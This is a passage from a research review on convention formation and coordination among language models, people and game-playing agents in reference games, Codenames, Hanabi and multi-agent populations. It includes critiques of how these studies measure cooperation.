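Wang and colleagues also found that failures became more likely late in a session, and took this as a sign that the models made poor use of earlier rounds. A simpler explanation is that each failure ended its session. The program stopped a session as soon as a player mentioned a tag, and all 45 sessions ended that way. There were also 45 unsuccessful rounds, and these are probably the same rounds. If so, the 95% success rate would mostly reflect how long the players kept the tags secret.

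The leaks also cut the games short. A piece was the target 1.7 times on average in a GPT-5 session and 3.9 times in a human one, so the models had fewer chances to shorten their descriptions. Game length can't fully explain the difference, which was already present at the second mention, but the models might have adapted later in longer games.

The overlap measure also has a weakness, because it counts any turn with at least one expression that the partners share. GPT-5's turns averaged about 59 words, so nearly all of them would count, with or without a pact. When Wang and colleagues measured how much shared wording each round contained, real GPT-5 pairs had slightly more than artificial ones in the middle of the game. The real pairs may have built up a little common wording that the main measure was too coarse to detect.

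The two control groups were not quite equivalent either. Artificial GPT-5 pairs described exactly the same piece, and all the sessions used the same sequence of boards. Artificial human pairs described pieces that had the same outline but could differ in colour or size, which probably lowered their overlap. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole human result, because overlap in the real pairs also grew during the game, from about 10% of turns in the first few rounds to about 30% by round 30.

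The study tested only one model, since replaced by newer ones, and did not test human-AI pairs. Its control works with any model, though. Without that control, high overlap between two copies means almost nothing.

### Giving models a reason to be brief

People have a reason to shorten their descriptions, since talking and typing take effort. GPT-5 had none. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, tested whether a cost for length would change how a model plays. They trained a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters in simulated games:

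1. A clue-giver model and a guesser model play 20 turns with four images, so each image comes up five times. Both see the whole history of the game.
2. On each turn, the clue-giver writes four descriptions of the target, and the guesser responds to each one separately.
3. The program picks out the shortest description that led to the right image.
4. Training makes the clue-giver prefer that description to any that was longer or led to a wrong guess.

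Suppose the four descriptions are "bird", "bird facing left", "bird with a triangle tail" and "black bird shape with a long tail". If the guesser gets only the first one wrong, the clue-giver learns to prefer "bird facing left" to the other three. This procedure doesn't reward the clue-giver for reusing its earlier words. But later in a game, a guesser who has seen "bird facing left" may understand "bird", so the clue-giver can learn to prefer the shorter message.

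The trained model then played new games with human guessers. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter while the guessers' success rose by 16%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. The model reused its earlier words, and by the fourth time an image came up, guessers responded to its descriptions 52% faster for photographs and 35% faster for tangrams.

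A version trained on success alone instead wrote messages that became 7% longer during the game. People guessed more accurately from them than from the shorter messages, but did not improve with time. Rewarding only success gives a model no incentive to form a pact if a long description already works, and GPT-5's long descriptions nearly always did.

People could understand the trained model's labels even though it had practised only with another model. Hanabi agents trained in self-play, by contrast, often develop codes that outsiders can't follow. The difference may be that both Gemma players started from ordinary English, and that every game used new images, so a code for particular images would not have helped. Vaduguru and colleagues did not test whether the model returns to a longer description after a misunderstanding, as people tend to, so it may have learned only to say less each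 time an image comes up.

Hua and colleagues instead trained models on human examples. They collected cases from television scripts where a character mentions something again in fewer words, and trained two small models to prefer the shorter second mention. Over the course of a game with object names, Gemma 2 shortened its messages by 26% and Llama 3.1 by 14%. Gemma's messages ended at 31 characters, compared with 17 for the people who adapted. Both methods show that a model can learn the habit, so ordinary models probably lack it because of how developers train them, not because they can't learn it.

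### What each measure leaves open

If messages get shorter during a game while accuracy holds steady or rises, this suggests that the partners have agreed on a convention. Brevity alone isn't enough, because a short message may simply be a bad one. When Vaduguru and colleagues rewarded only brevity, the messages for photographs got shorter and a GPT-5-mini guesser's accuracy fell almost to chance. A message may also be short from the start because the target has a well-known name.

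Consistent wording can come from mere repetition. IDEFICS and LLaVA had very low novelty rates in Hua and Artzi's test because they tended to repeat their first message for each photograph, even when the guesser had misunderstood it. The Gemma model trained on success alone also repeated whole messages. The artificial pairs showed that partners' wording can also overlap heavily just because they have the same vocabulary.

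High accuracy can mean that the messages worked or that something else revealed the answer. In one version of Hua and Artzi's test, each photograph kept the same letter throughout the game, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus eventually guessed every target correctly. They could have done this without looking at the pictures, by matching a message to an earlier one and repeating the letter that had been correct.

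The clearest test of a pact is to change the partner. People go back to long descriptions with a newcomer, because they know the newcomer hasn't learned the label. None of these studies replaced a model's partner mid-game. The artificial pairs are the nearest substitute, but they show only whether two players' words match, not whether a player would have spoken differently to a stranger. A model trained to shorten its messages would be a good one to test with a new partner. If it said "martini" to a guesser who had just joined, it would have learned to be brief without keeping track of who had agreed to what.

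### Conventions in a population of models

A community convention has to spread among players who have mostly never met. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether language models can produce one. The experiment used 24 copies of one model. A program repeatedly picked two copies at random, and each chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see its last five games. The prompt described a game with one other player and did not mention a population.

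With Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the whole population was using the same letter by about round 15, while Llama 2 took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Much simpler agents can reach agreement too. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes the standard naming game, in which each agent keeps a list of names. If the name the speaker says is already on the hearer's list, both delete all their other names. If not, the hearer adds it. Agreement over time follows a curve much like that of the language models, so agents can reach agreement without reasoning about each other.

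More surprisingly, the population of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M more often than on Q, even though agents picked M 50.8% of the time in their first game, which is indistinguishable from chance. The bias came from how agents responded to their early games, so testing one agent without any history would not have revealed it. An agent that had first played M against a Q and then Q against an M chose M next 85% of the time, while an agent with the same history but the letters reversed chose Q only 45% of the time. Because every agent was a copy of the same model, they all leaned the same way and the imbalance grew.

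These populations therefore built their conventions, but they also had something in common from the start. No agent started with a chosen letter, but all the agents ran on the same model, whose tendencies made some letters more likely to become the convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues did not mix different models, whose tendencies might cancel out.

They also added agents that always played the losing letter, to see what share of the population it would take to overturn an established convention. In experiments with people, it took about 25%. Among the models, it took from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population had settled on. Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents.

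In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that the simulation's code discards an agent's other names after a match, which makes later matches more likely whatever the model does. Their second objection was that the models may be reproducing published research. When they showed the game's rules to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game in which a player should repeat a choice that had worked. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

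In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that the rule for discarding names is a standard part of the naming game. They also asked several models whether the prompt described one opponent or a population, and every answer was that it described one opponent. A prompt read that way gives a model no reason to apply research about populations. And if every agent stuck to the first letter that worked, different pairs would settle on different letters and the population would never agree.

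Simple arithmetic supports the reply. After a single game, Llama 3.1 agents nearly always repeated a success and switched after a failure. If they did only that, with two letters to choose from, the population would never move towards agreement. Neither player changes after a match, and the players swap letters after a mismatch, so the number using each letter stays the same. The consensus must therefore depend on how agents use the rest of their memory, which the textbook advice to repeat a success does not cover. Barrie and Törnberg are still right that recognising the game could influence the models' choices in other ways. They suggest using a game that no model could have read about, though such a game is hard to devise.

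Later studies have looked at what decides the outcome. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) extends the experiment to GPT-4o and other models of 2024 and early 2025, and varies which agents can meet. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) examines whether a consensus reflects reasoning, bias or luck, and finds that chance matters less in larger populations and when agents can tell each other more. So in a large population, even a slight shared preference like the one for M could decide the outcome almost every time.

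## Do these agents coordinate with people?

An agent can play well with copies of itself, and even with other agents, and still confuse a human partner. The only direct way to test for this is to have people play with the agent. Such studies are slow and expensive, so they are far rarer than tests between agents.

### People and GPT-5 describing tangrams

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies and mixed pairs. Each pair played 50 rounds with the same ten tangrams, and each figure was the target once in every block of ten rounds. In each round, the clue-giver sent one description, the guesser picked a figure, and both then saw the target and the guesser's choice. The players then swapped roles. The 109 human participants were students who did not know whether their partner was a person or a model.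 The model was GPT-5 as of October 2025, set to a low level of reasoning.

| | Two people | Two copies of GPT-5 | A person and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first block | 81% | 56% | 54% |
| Accuracy, last block | 93% | 99% | about 70% |
| Words per description, first block | 20 | 58 | in between |
| Words per description, last block | 6 | 56 | about 30 |
| Word overlap with the figure's previous description, last block (0 to 1) | 0.43 | about 0.86 | 0.30 |
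| Descriptions based on an analogy, such as "the ice skater" | 68% | 5% | 24% |

All three kinds of pair improved, but the mixed pairs finished below the level at which the human pairs had started.

The GPT-5 pairs' accuracy rose from 56% to 86% by the second block, so they learned something during the game and did not rely only on the vocabulary they shared from the start. What they learned may have been quite simple. Both players saw the right answer after every round, and the descriptions hardly changed between blocks, so a guesser could succeed by remembering which figure a description had belonged to last time. This is a convention in the loose sense, but its descriptions are 56 words long, and few people would want to use it.

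Several things went wrong in the mixed pairs. GPT-5 tended to list shapes and positions, while people compared the figures to familiar things. GPT-5 also often failed to adopt the labels that people proposed, and people wrote longer descriptions for GPT-5 than for one another. In most combinations of players, the clue-giver reused more of a figure's last description if it had worked than if it had failed. The exception was when GPT-5 described a figure to a person. It was then no more likely to keep a label that the person had understood than one that had misled them.

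In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. The mixed pairs then wrote messages about as short as those of human pairs. Their accuracy rose slightly, but both accuracy and overlap in wording remained well below the human level. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions were brief, consistent and highly accurate.

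Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need to see the figures in similar ways and to remember and repeat what worked. That would explain why each kind of player did well with its own kind. But the researchers had refined the instructions by watching GPT-5 play with itself, which may have favoured descriptions that GPT-5 in particular could follow. The Gemma model that Vaduguru and colleagues trained for success and brevity did work well with human guessers, but it only gave clues and had only four images to tell apart.

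### Why did pairs of models improve in one study and not in another?

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and found that pairs of models got worse. The clue-giver described 12 pictures of baskets in order, one by one, so that the guesser could put a second set in the same order. The guesser's set also included a few extra baskets. Each of the 89 pairs did this four times.

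Human pairs improved from 80% accuracy to more than 90%, while pairs of GPT-5.2 fell from 92% to 77%. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy started at 85% and dropped by about 15 points per round. When a person described them to GPT-5.2, first-round accuracy was the lowest of any pairing and did not improve, although these pairs wrote the most.

| | Jones and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
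|---|---|---|
| Roles | Swapped after every round | Fixed |
| Conversation | One description per round | Free text chat |
| How the clue-giver knows the target | The program marks it | The clue-giver works through a list of 12 |
| Feedback | After every choice | After every 12 baskets |
| Model and reasoning | GPT-5, low | GPT-5.2, none |
| Accuracy of two copies | 56% to 99% | 92% to 77% |

Swapping roles could well help, because a player who has just guessed from a partner's description can use the same words when it is their turn to describe the figure. In a game with fixed roles, the guesser has less influence on the wording. But the studies differ in too many other ways to show that the roles explain the difference in results.

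One of those differences is the starting point, since pairs that begin at 92% have little room to improve. Another is that the GPT-5.2 clue-givers sometimes lost their place, which caused part of the drop in accuracy. After the first round, they occasionally described the baskets in the wrong order or described the wrong basket. In one game, the human guesser pointed out that the basket was already in place, and GPT-5.2 replied as if nothing was wrong. Such errors are much less likely in the tangram game, where the program marks the target.

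The level of reasoning may matter too. Zeng and colleagues turned reasoning off to keep the conversation moving, but they also ran a few extra games between copies of the model with it on. In the last round, these pairs placed 92% of the baskets correctly with low or medium reasoning and 100% with high reasoning. They still see no sign of common ground, because accuracy did not rise steadily and the descriptions stayed long. Each setting had only one or two games, so a single basket could change a score by eight points. Even so, the results give some reason to think that GPT-5.2 would have declined less with reasoning on. Testing the effect of roles would require running either game twice and changing only whether the players swap roles.

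Both studies found that pairs made up of a person and a model did worse than human pairs, and had particular trouble when the model described things to the person. Swapping roles did not prevent this.

### Two Hanabi partners from 2021

Researchers had compared scores with people's opinions of their partners before language models could play these games. For *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play with two of the best agents of the time. One had learned the game with Other-Play, the method designed to make agents compatible with strangers. The other was SmartBot, which followed hand-written rules. Each person played three games with each agent without knowing which was which.

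The researchers expected the learned agent, Other-Play, to score higher and be more popular than SmartBot. Scores did not differ significantly, and people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. Three people scored 24 out of 25 in a game with Other-Play, and all three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and only 35 with SmartBot.

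Experienced players were especially critical of the Other-Play agent, while novices rated the two agents about equally. Experts have firm expectations about what a hint means, and Other-Play agents can still use private codes that violate those expectations. One player complained about the Other-Play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Some people reported a low mental workload when playing with it because they had given up trying to cooperate.

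The study was small, most of the participants considered themselves experienced, and three games per agent may have been too few to detect a moderate difference in scores. It still shows that agents that do well with other agents may not do well with people. Other-Play agents trained in the same way had averaged about 22 points with one another, but only 15.8 in an earlier small test with people.

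Older games between people and AI agents suggest how such misunderstandings arise. Fukushima and colleagues analysed records, published in 2017, of 2,040 Hanabi games that people played with one of three rule-based agents. Two of the agents chose hints to prompt a particular action from the person. The third, Outer, gave informative hints without aiming at any action. People took about the same risks with all three. Based only on the literal content of the hints, 38% to 41% of the cards they played would be expected to fail. The actual failure rate was 34% with Outer and as low as 14% with one of the others. People apparently read intentions into every agent's hints, including Outer's. Two very active participants made more than half of the plays, but the contrast with Outer also held when the researchers compared games by the same person.

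### Stand-ins for human players

If people are too expensive to recruit for every test, researchers can build programs that imitate them. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) did this for Hanabi in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. All the players followed the H-Group conventions, a large set of techniques that the site's community developed.

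The researchers made four stand-ins, two for each team size, in two stages:

1. A network learns to predict which move a human player made in each situation. The result is an imitation agent, which copies people well in familiar positions but can go badly wrong in unfamiliar ones. With three players, teams of these agents lost all their lives in about 70% of games.
2. The agent then improves by playing with itself, but it pays a penalty for departing from the imitation agent's choices.

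The quantity that the second stage tries to make small is

loss = (1 − λ) × L_play + λ × D(imitation agent ‖ stand-in)

L_play is lower when the agent plays better. D measures how much the two agents' move probabilities differ, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the agent could drift towards a private code, as ordinary self-play agents do. The finished stand-ins averaged about 21 to 23 points when playing with copies of themselves and lost all their lives in fewer than 1% of games.

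Dizdarević and colleagues released only 3,079 of the human games and kept the stand-ins on their own server. A research team must register its experiment in advance and gets a single run of 1,000 games. These limits make it hard to tune an agent to the stand-ins and encourage methods that need little human data. The table gives average scores with the stand-ins, counting a game as 0 if the players lost all their lives.

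| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | – |
| Trained as a partner for an imitation agent | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with a description of the H-Group conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Imitation of the released games only | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Stand-ins playing with each other | 22.76 | 20.86 |

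The best two-player agent used no human games. Off-belief learning builds its conventions from the literal content of hints, and human conventions may be similar enough to be compatible with them. Human data can help more when there is plenty of it. The agent in the second row learned from the released games, but a version based on the full collection averaged 22.59 with two players.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, lost all its lives in at least half of its two-player games. It played only 100 games per condition because of the cost, and much stronger models have since replaced it.

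There is reasonable evidence that the stand-ins resemble the people in the data. In two-player games they had not trained on, their first choice matched the human move 63% of the time. With three players, the figure was 43% to 44%. They also gave hints about as often as people did and had similar amounts of information about the cards they played. These last two measures are coarse, since players with incompatible codes could give equally many hints. The second stage of training made the stand-ins more reliable but slightly worse at predicting human moves than the imitation agents they came from.

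A stand-in responds to its partner during a game, unlike the recorded clues in the replayed Decrypto games. But its network doesn't change between games, whereas a person may learn a partner's habits, lose patience or stop giving hints. The stand-in also has no opinion of its partner to report. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate check would be to have people play with the stand-ins. Until somebody does this, the scores are best used to choose which agents to test with people.

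### Which people?

The stand-ins represent regulars on hanab.live, who have studied a published system called the H-Group conventions. A casual player who has never seen the system may find their hints as puzzling as those of a self-play agent. Describing the system to DeepSeek-R1 raised its average score in two-player games from 5.4 to 9.9 points. An agent that does well with these stand-ins has shown that it can play with people who use H-Group conventions, but it might do worse with a family playing at home.

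Word games have the same problem, because even ordinary associations vary between people. *Modeling Cross-Cultural Pragmatic Inference with Codenames Duet* (Shaikh, Ziems and colleagues, 2023) reports 794 games, with 7,703 turns, played by 153 people recruited online. In Codenames Duet, two players work as one team and take turns giving clues, each with a separate map of the same 25 words. The researchers used 100 abstract words with several meanings, to give the players room to disagree. The players won only 199 games, about 25%. In one misunderstanding, the clue-giver said "slip" for "fall" and "drop", but the guesser thought of a slip of paper and chose "receipt" and "check".

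The players also answered questions about their age, country, education, personality, politics and moral values. Shaikh and colleagues trained two small language models to predict the players' choices, with and without this information. The table shows how closely the words from T5, generally the better model, matched the players' own on a 100-point scale.

| What the model predicts | Without background | With the most helpful background | Most helpful information |
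|---|---|---|---|
| Which words the clue-giver targets | 32.6 | 34.6 | Moral and political values |
| The clue | 23.9 | 26.5 | Moral and political values |
| The guesses | 65.0 | 67.3 | Age, country and native language |

With background information, the model sometimes gave clues that relied on more specific knowledge. It changed its clue for "bond" from "connection" to "james", and its clue for "undertaker" from "funeral" to "wrestler". Each new clue would be excellent for a partner who knows the film character or wrestler it refers to, but poor for one who doesn't.

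The gains are small, and the table shows only the best of five sets of background information for each task. The other model, BART, often did worse with background information than without it. A further task was to predict whether a guess would be correct, where random answers would score 0.50. Personality data raised the best result from 0.57 to 0.67, but age, country and native language alone lowered it. So the study supports the general claim that background affects how people give and interpret clues, but it doesn't show which traits matter or how much. Most of the players were white and many were from North America, so the study also reveals little about the rest of the world.

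An agent may not need to know a partner's background in advance. White, Pandey and Pan (2024), in *Communicate to Play*, used the same games to build simulated guessers whose word associations reflected different groups of players. Their clue-giver starts with a model of each group, checks which one best fits the partner's guesses so far, and chooses its next clue for that kind of guesser. It won significantly more often than a clue-giver that used the same associations for everyone. All the players in this test were programs, so it is unclear whether the method would help a real person. The method also treats a partner as a member of a group, although two people of the same age, country and politics can have quite different associations.

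### Scores and opinions of the partner

The preference for SmartBot raised the question of whether people would ever prefer a learned agent. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 241 people and eight Hanabi agents. Each person played four games with each of two agents and rated both for teamwork, trust and predictability. Off-belief learning agents were among the highest rated, so people do not object to learned agents as such. This time SmartBot and the Other-Play agent received similar ratings, perhaps because fewer participants were experts.

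A team's score was a poor guide to how its human member rated the agent. The correlation between the two was 0.35, and it fell to 0.20 when an agent that moved at random was excluded. At 0.20, scores accounted for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. The agents' average scores with a range of other AI agents predicted ratings even less well, with no significant correlation once the random agent was excluded.

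Obvious blunders seem to matter a great deal. Participants could press a button whenever they found the agent's last move questionable. In 43% of the presses that followed a played card, the agent should already have known that the card was unplayable. The team loses one life for such a move, which it can often withstand, but the move may also convince the person that the agent ignores what it is told.

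Judging an agent only by people's opinions of it can overstate how much it has improved. When Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to write short, humanlike descriptions, people rated it as more helpful and adaptable, and 59% believed it was human, up from 12%. But pairs of a person and GPT-5 still made far more mistakes than pairs of people.

A person's answers can also show how the team reached its score. In the basket game, people rated human partners at 4.3 to 4.9 out of 5 for qualities such as helpfulness and adaptability, and GPT-5.2 mostly below 3. Those who described baskets to GPT-5.2 had to write far more than they would for a human guesser, which an accuracy figure does not show. In Hanabi, a team may reach a respectable score because the person has stopped expecting the agent to cooperate and is working around it.

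The two measures sometimes agree. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) tested three AI partners with 66 people in a task that did not depend on language. The best partner scored about 30% higher than either of the others, and 48 of the 66 people ranked it first. Players may easily notice a difference that large, whereas the Hanabi scores in 2021 were too close to determine players' opinions.

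Comparing opinions across studies is still difficult because research teams tend to write their own questions. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops standard scales for this purpose, using data from 409 people. In one of its three studies, 94 people played two rounds of Hanabi with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based agent and a learned one.

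## When does a score misrepresent cooperation?

A team can win at Codenames because its rivals broke a rule, or lose at Hanabi because a program could not read its moves. Neither result shows much about how well the partners worked together. The NeurIPS 2025 competition's organisers checked their results for such problems and found many in Codenames.

### Games that end in a mistake

According to *MINDGAMES*, 76 teams entered 944 agents. Besides Codenames, the agents played Colonel Blotto (two players secretly divide troops between battlefields), a three-player prisoner's dilemma and Secret Mafia (a hidden minority tries to avoid being voted out). The agents competed on an open ladder from July to October 2025, and those that qualified then played a final stage.

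The four players in a game of Codenames were usually four different agents. A team lost immediately if its clue-giver gave an illegal clue, typically a word on the grid. In one early game, a clue-giver whose partner had to find BIRD gave the clue "bird, 3". On the ladder, 85.4% of Codenames games failed, nearly all because of an illegal clue. A few reached a limit of 80 moves, and a team won one of these with only one word uncovered, because its rivals had uncovered none. In the final stage, 38.6% of games (339 of 879) ended with an illegal clue.

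The table shows the final-stage Codenames records of the top three agents in the division for models of up to 9 billion parameters. The ranking combines results from Codenames, Colonel Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma. In2AI ranked first overall but third in Codenames.

| Agent | Games | No errors | Ended by its own illegal clue | Ended by another player's illegal clue | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
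| In2AI | 69 | 31 | 4 | 34 | 39 |
| STARS | 69 | 28 | 17 | 24 | 28 |
| RLGaming | 69 | 27 | 6 | 36 | 40 |

*MINDGAMES* attributes the 34 errors in In2AI's record to opponents, but "opponent" probably means any other player, including a partner. The released data use the word that way, listing a player's partner under "opponent_names". The win totals also support this reading. If rivals had made all 34 errors, In2AI would have won those 34 games and only five of its 31 games without errors. By the same reasoning, the three agents together would have won just 15% of their error-free games, which is very unlikely because the agents in this division played in one shared pool.

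An illegal clue ends the game, and only clue-givers can give one. When In2AI was guessing, either its partner or the rival clue-giver could end the game this way. When In2AI gave the clues, the rival clue-giver was the only other agent who could. If the other agents all erred equally often, about 11 of the 34 errors came from partners and made In2AI lose, while about 23 came from rivals and made it win. In2AI would then have won 16 of its 31 error-free games, about what one would expect from evenly matched agents. On this estimate, about 23 of In2AI's 39 wins came from a rival's illegal clue.

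In2AI gave an illegal clue in roughly one in eight of the games where it was the clue-giver, and STARS did so in about half. Avoiding illegal clues is part of playing Codenames, but a few lines of code can check whether a word is on the grid, so this difference reveals little about how well an agent understands its partner.

It is better to report both the full record and the error-free games, and to state which player made each error, than to count only the error-free games. Counting only those would hide the rule-breaking. With 31 games, it would also leave the win rate uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way, which is too much to rank similar agents.

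### A warning rule

*MINDGAMES* proposes a rule for spotting unreliable leaderboards. If more than about 30% of games contain an error, and the typical failed game ends before half the expected length, an agent's rank reflects how well it survives other players' failures more than how well it plays.

| Game | Final-stage games with an error | Length of failed games | Does the warning apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
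| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | – | No |
| Colonel Blotto | 8.5% | 3 to 4 turns | No |
| Codenames | 38.6% | 3 to 4 turns | Probably, but only just |
| Secret Mafia | 50.3% | Under 3 turns, out of a usual 8 to 12 | Yes |

Codenames clearly exceeds the first limit. The second has to be estimated, because the reported average of 6.5 turns for final-stage games includes failed games. If failed games lasted about 3.5 turns, the others averaged about 8.4, so failed games ended at about 42% of full length. If failed games lasted 4 turns, the figure would be almost exactly half. The rule also calls for the median length of failed games, but these figures are averages for the top agents. The organisers describe the Codenames ranking as a mixture of skill and avoiding errors, which seems about right.

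The prisoner's dilemma had no errors because the software replaces any invalid move with "cooperate". An agent that produces nonsense therefore appears in the records as cooperative, and anyone who counts cooperative moves will overestimate how often agents chose to cooperate.

### Two Hanabi scores for one model

DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) scored 6 out of 25 in two-player Hanabi in SPIN-Bench, a 2025 collection of tests by Yao and colleagues. When Ramesh and colleagues gave the same model a simple prompt, it averaged 14.2, a typical score for the reasoning models in their study.

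Studies of Hanabi often differ in how they score a team that loses all its lives. Suppose a cautious team scores 14 in every game. A bold team scores 18 in seven games out of ten but loses its last life in the other three, after scoring 15 points. The bold team averages 17.1 if it keeps those points and 12.6 if lost games count as 0, so the scoring rule determines which team looks better. The rule greatly affects DeepSeek-R1's average of 5.4 with the stand-ins for human players built by Dizdarević and colleagues. Lost games counted as 0 in that study, and the model lost at least half its games, so the games it survived must have averaged about 11 points or more. But the scoring rule can't explain the gap between 6 and 14.2, because Ramesh and colleagues say that SPIN-Bench also lets losing teams keep their points.

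The prompt is an unlikely explanation too. On one five-player deal, Grok-3-mini averaged 14.5 points with SPIN-Bench's prompt and 12.2 with the simplest prompt used by Ramesh and colleagues. If DeepSeek-R1 reacts similarly, SPIN-Bench's prompt should have raised its score. It may well not, because models in this study often reacted differently to the same change of prompt.

Chance may have contributed to the gap of 8 points, though it could hardly have produced all of it unless SPIN-Bench used very few games. Ramesh and colleagues point out that SPIN-Bench reports neither its number of games nor its random seeds, which fix the order of the deck. Using the same seeds for every model keeps any model from getting easier cards. Even over ten games, if a team's scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, its average is uncertain by about 2 points either way. Using the same deck doesn't remove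 this variation, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Grok-3-mini averaged 12.2 over ten games with the same deck, but one of those games ended with 3 points and the other nine averaged 13.2.

Another possible cause is how the programs handle unreadable replies. Ramesh and colleagues found that DeepSeek models sometimes answered in the wrong format, and they advise researchers to keep asking until the model gives a valid move. DeepSeek-R1 had similar trouble in Codenames, where it left out required labels. If SPIN-Bench's program counted such replies as bad moves, the score would fall even if the model had chosen well. This is only a guess, and testing it would require running the model through both programs on the same decks.

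Fixed seeds also have a drawback, because a model may train on games that use them. When Ramesh and colleagues trained a small model on games from their ten standard decks, they tested it on five others so it could not benefit from positions it had already seen. As a result, the trained model played with different decks from the models they compared it with.

### Testing whether the messages helped

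Two agents may exchange sensible messages and win even if the messages contributed nothing. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish positive signalling, where a player's messages depend on what it sees or plans to do, from positive listening, where the messages change how its partner acts. In small games where each agent sent a message before acting, the researchers found that messages could predict the sender's next action while having little effect on the partner.

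An experimenter can test whether an agent uses its partner's messages by changing the message and leaving everything else the same. In Codenames, the guesser could receive a clue meant for a different grid. Some guesses would still be right by chance, since a random first guess by the starting team is right 36% of the time (9 in 25). If the guesser does much better with real clues than with swapped ones, the content of the clues must be helping. Swapping messages is often a better test than removing them, since an agent used to receiving messages may play badly without one just because the situation is unfamiliar.

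In Hanabi, a swapped hint could be false, which the rules don't allow. The program could instead replace the player's hint with a random legal one. That hint would still be true, but the partner could no longer learn anything from the player's choice of hint. But some of the fall in the score would come from random hints giving less useful facts, so the test would not isolate the effect of the implied meanings.

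Leaving out the message helps measure how much the players already share. In the word-guessing game studied by Potter and colleagues, for example, giving the guesser only the letter would show how often two models choose the same word without a hint.

### Talk and no talk in a Pokémon battle

In *Multi-agent LLM coordination in a Pokémon 2v2 environment*, Grabner (2026) varied how much two teammates could say to each other. Each side has two players, and each player controls one Pokémon at a time from a team of three. The opponents' exact abilities are hidden, and attack damage is partly random. Each turn, an agent reads a summary of the battle and a list of legal moves. It can send its partner a private message or choose a move, and the program shows the partner the chosen move.

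Two copies of Qwen3.8-27B played against a simple program that always picks the most damaging attack. Every condition used the same battles, and the two sides swapped teams so that neither had the better one more often. The table also shows how many tokens, or fragments of text, the model read.

| Condition | Battles won | Tokens read per battle |
|---|---|---|
| Partners talk until both have chosen | 64% | 978,000 |
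| One model controls both Pokémon | 54% | 450,000 |
| One message each | 52% | 654,000 |
| No talk | 42% | 259,000 |

Grabner concludes that talking helps, and that the benefit comes from the conversation itself and not only from planning both moves together. The first conclusion is plausible, but the second needs another control. Pynadath and Tambe's result on free communication implies that a single player with all the information can in principle do at least as well as two who talk, so the pair's extra ten percentage points can't come from sharing information. They may come from additional thinking, since each message gives the model another chance to examine the plan. In one battle, an agent corrected its partner's mistake about which attacks the rivals could resist.

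In the missing control, the model that commands both Pokémon would review its plan as many times as the talking partners exchange messages. If it then won 64% of its battles, the benefit would come from the review, and a second player would be unnecessary.

Grabner does not report the number of battles. With 100 per condition, the 22-point gap between free talk and no talk would be too large to attribute to chance, but the ten-point gap between free talk and a single controller would not. Establishing the smaller gap would take about 185 battles per condition, or perhaps somewhat fewer if every condition used the same battles. Seeing the partner's chosen move also provides information without any talk, and Grabner is still separating this effect from that of the messages.

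Hanabi scores can be compared with solo skill by letting players see their own cards, so that they don't need hints. Suppose a language model averages 15 points in the normal game. If it averages 17 when it can see its cards, most of its lost points come from poor card play. If it averages 24, most come from giving, interpreting or remembering hints badly. Ramesh and colleagues suggest showing a model its own hand to produce better training data, and the same setup would work as a test.

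### Ratings for players who win as a team

A team game produces one result for several players, so a rating system has to divide the credit among them. The NeurIPS competition used TrueSkill, which estimates each agent's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. It treats a team's strength as the sum of its members' skills. After a game, it raises the winners' ratings and lowers the losers', with larger changes when the result is surprising. An agent's rating therefore falls when its partner gives an illegal clue.

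Bad luck with partners can distort an agent's score. It evens out over many games, but 69 games may not be enough. In Codenames, the three highest-rated agents in the small-model division had ratings of 28.2, 26.7 and 26.6, with uncertainties of 1.5 to 2.0, so their order is unclear.

Adding up teammates' skills can misrepresent how well they cooperate, even over many games. It implies that two different agents will score somewhere between what each scores with a copy of itself. In Codenames, however, the word-embedding agents GloVe and Word2Vec did far worse together than either did with its own copy. No single number for each agent can describe such results, but a table of scores for every pair can.

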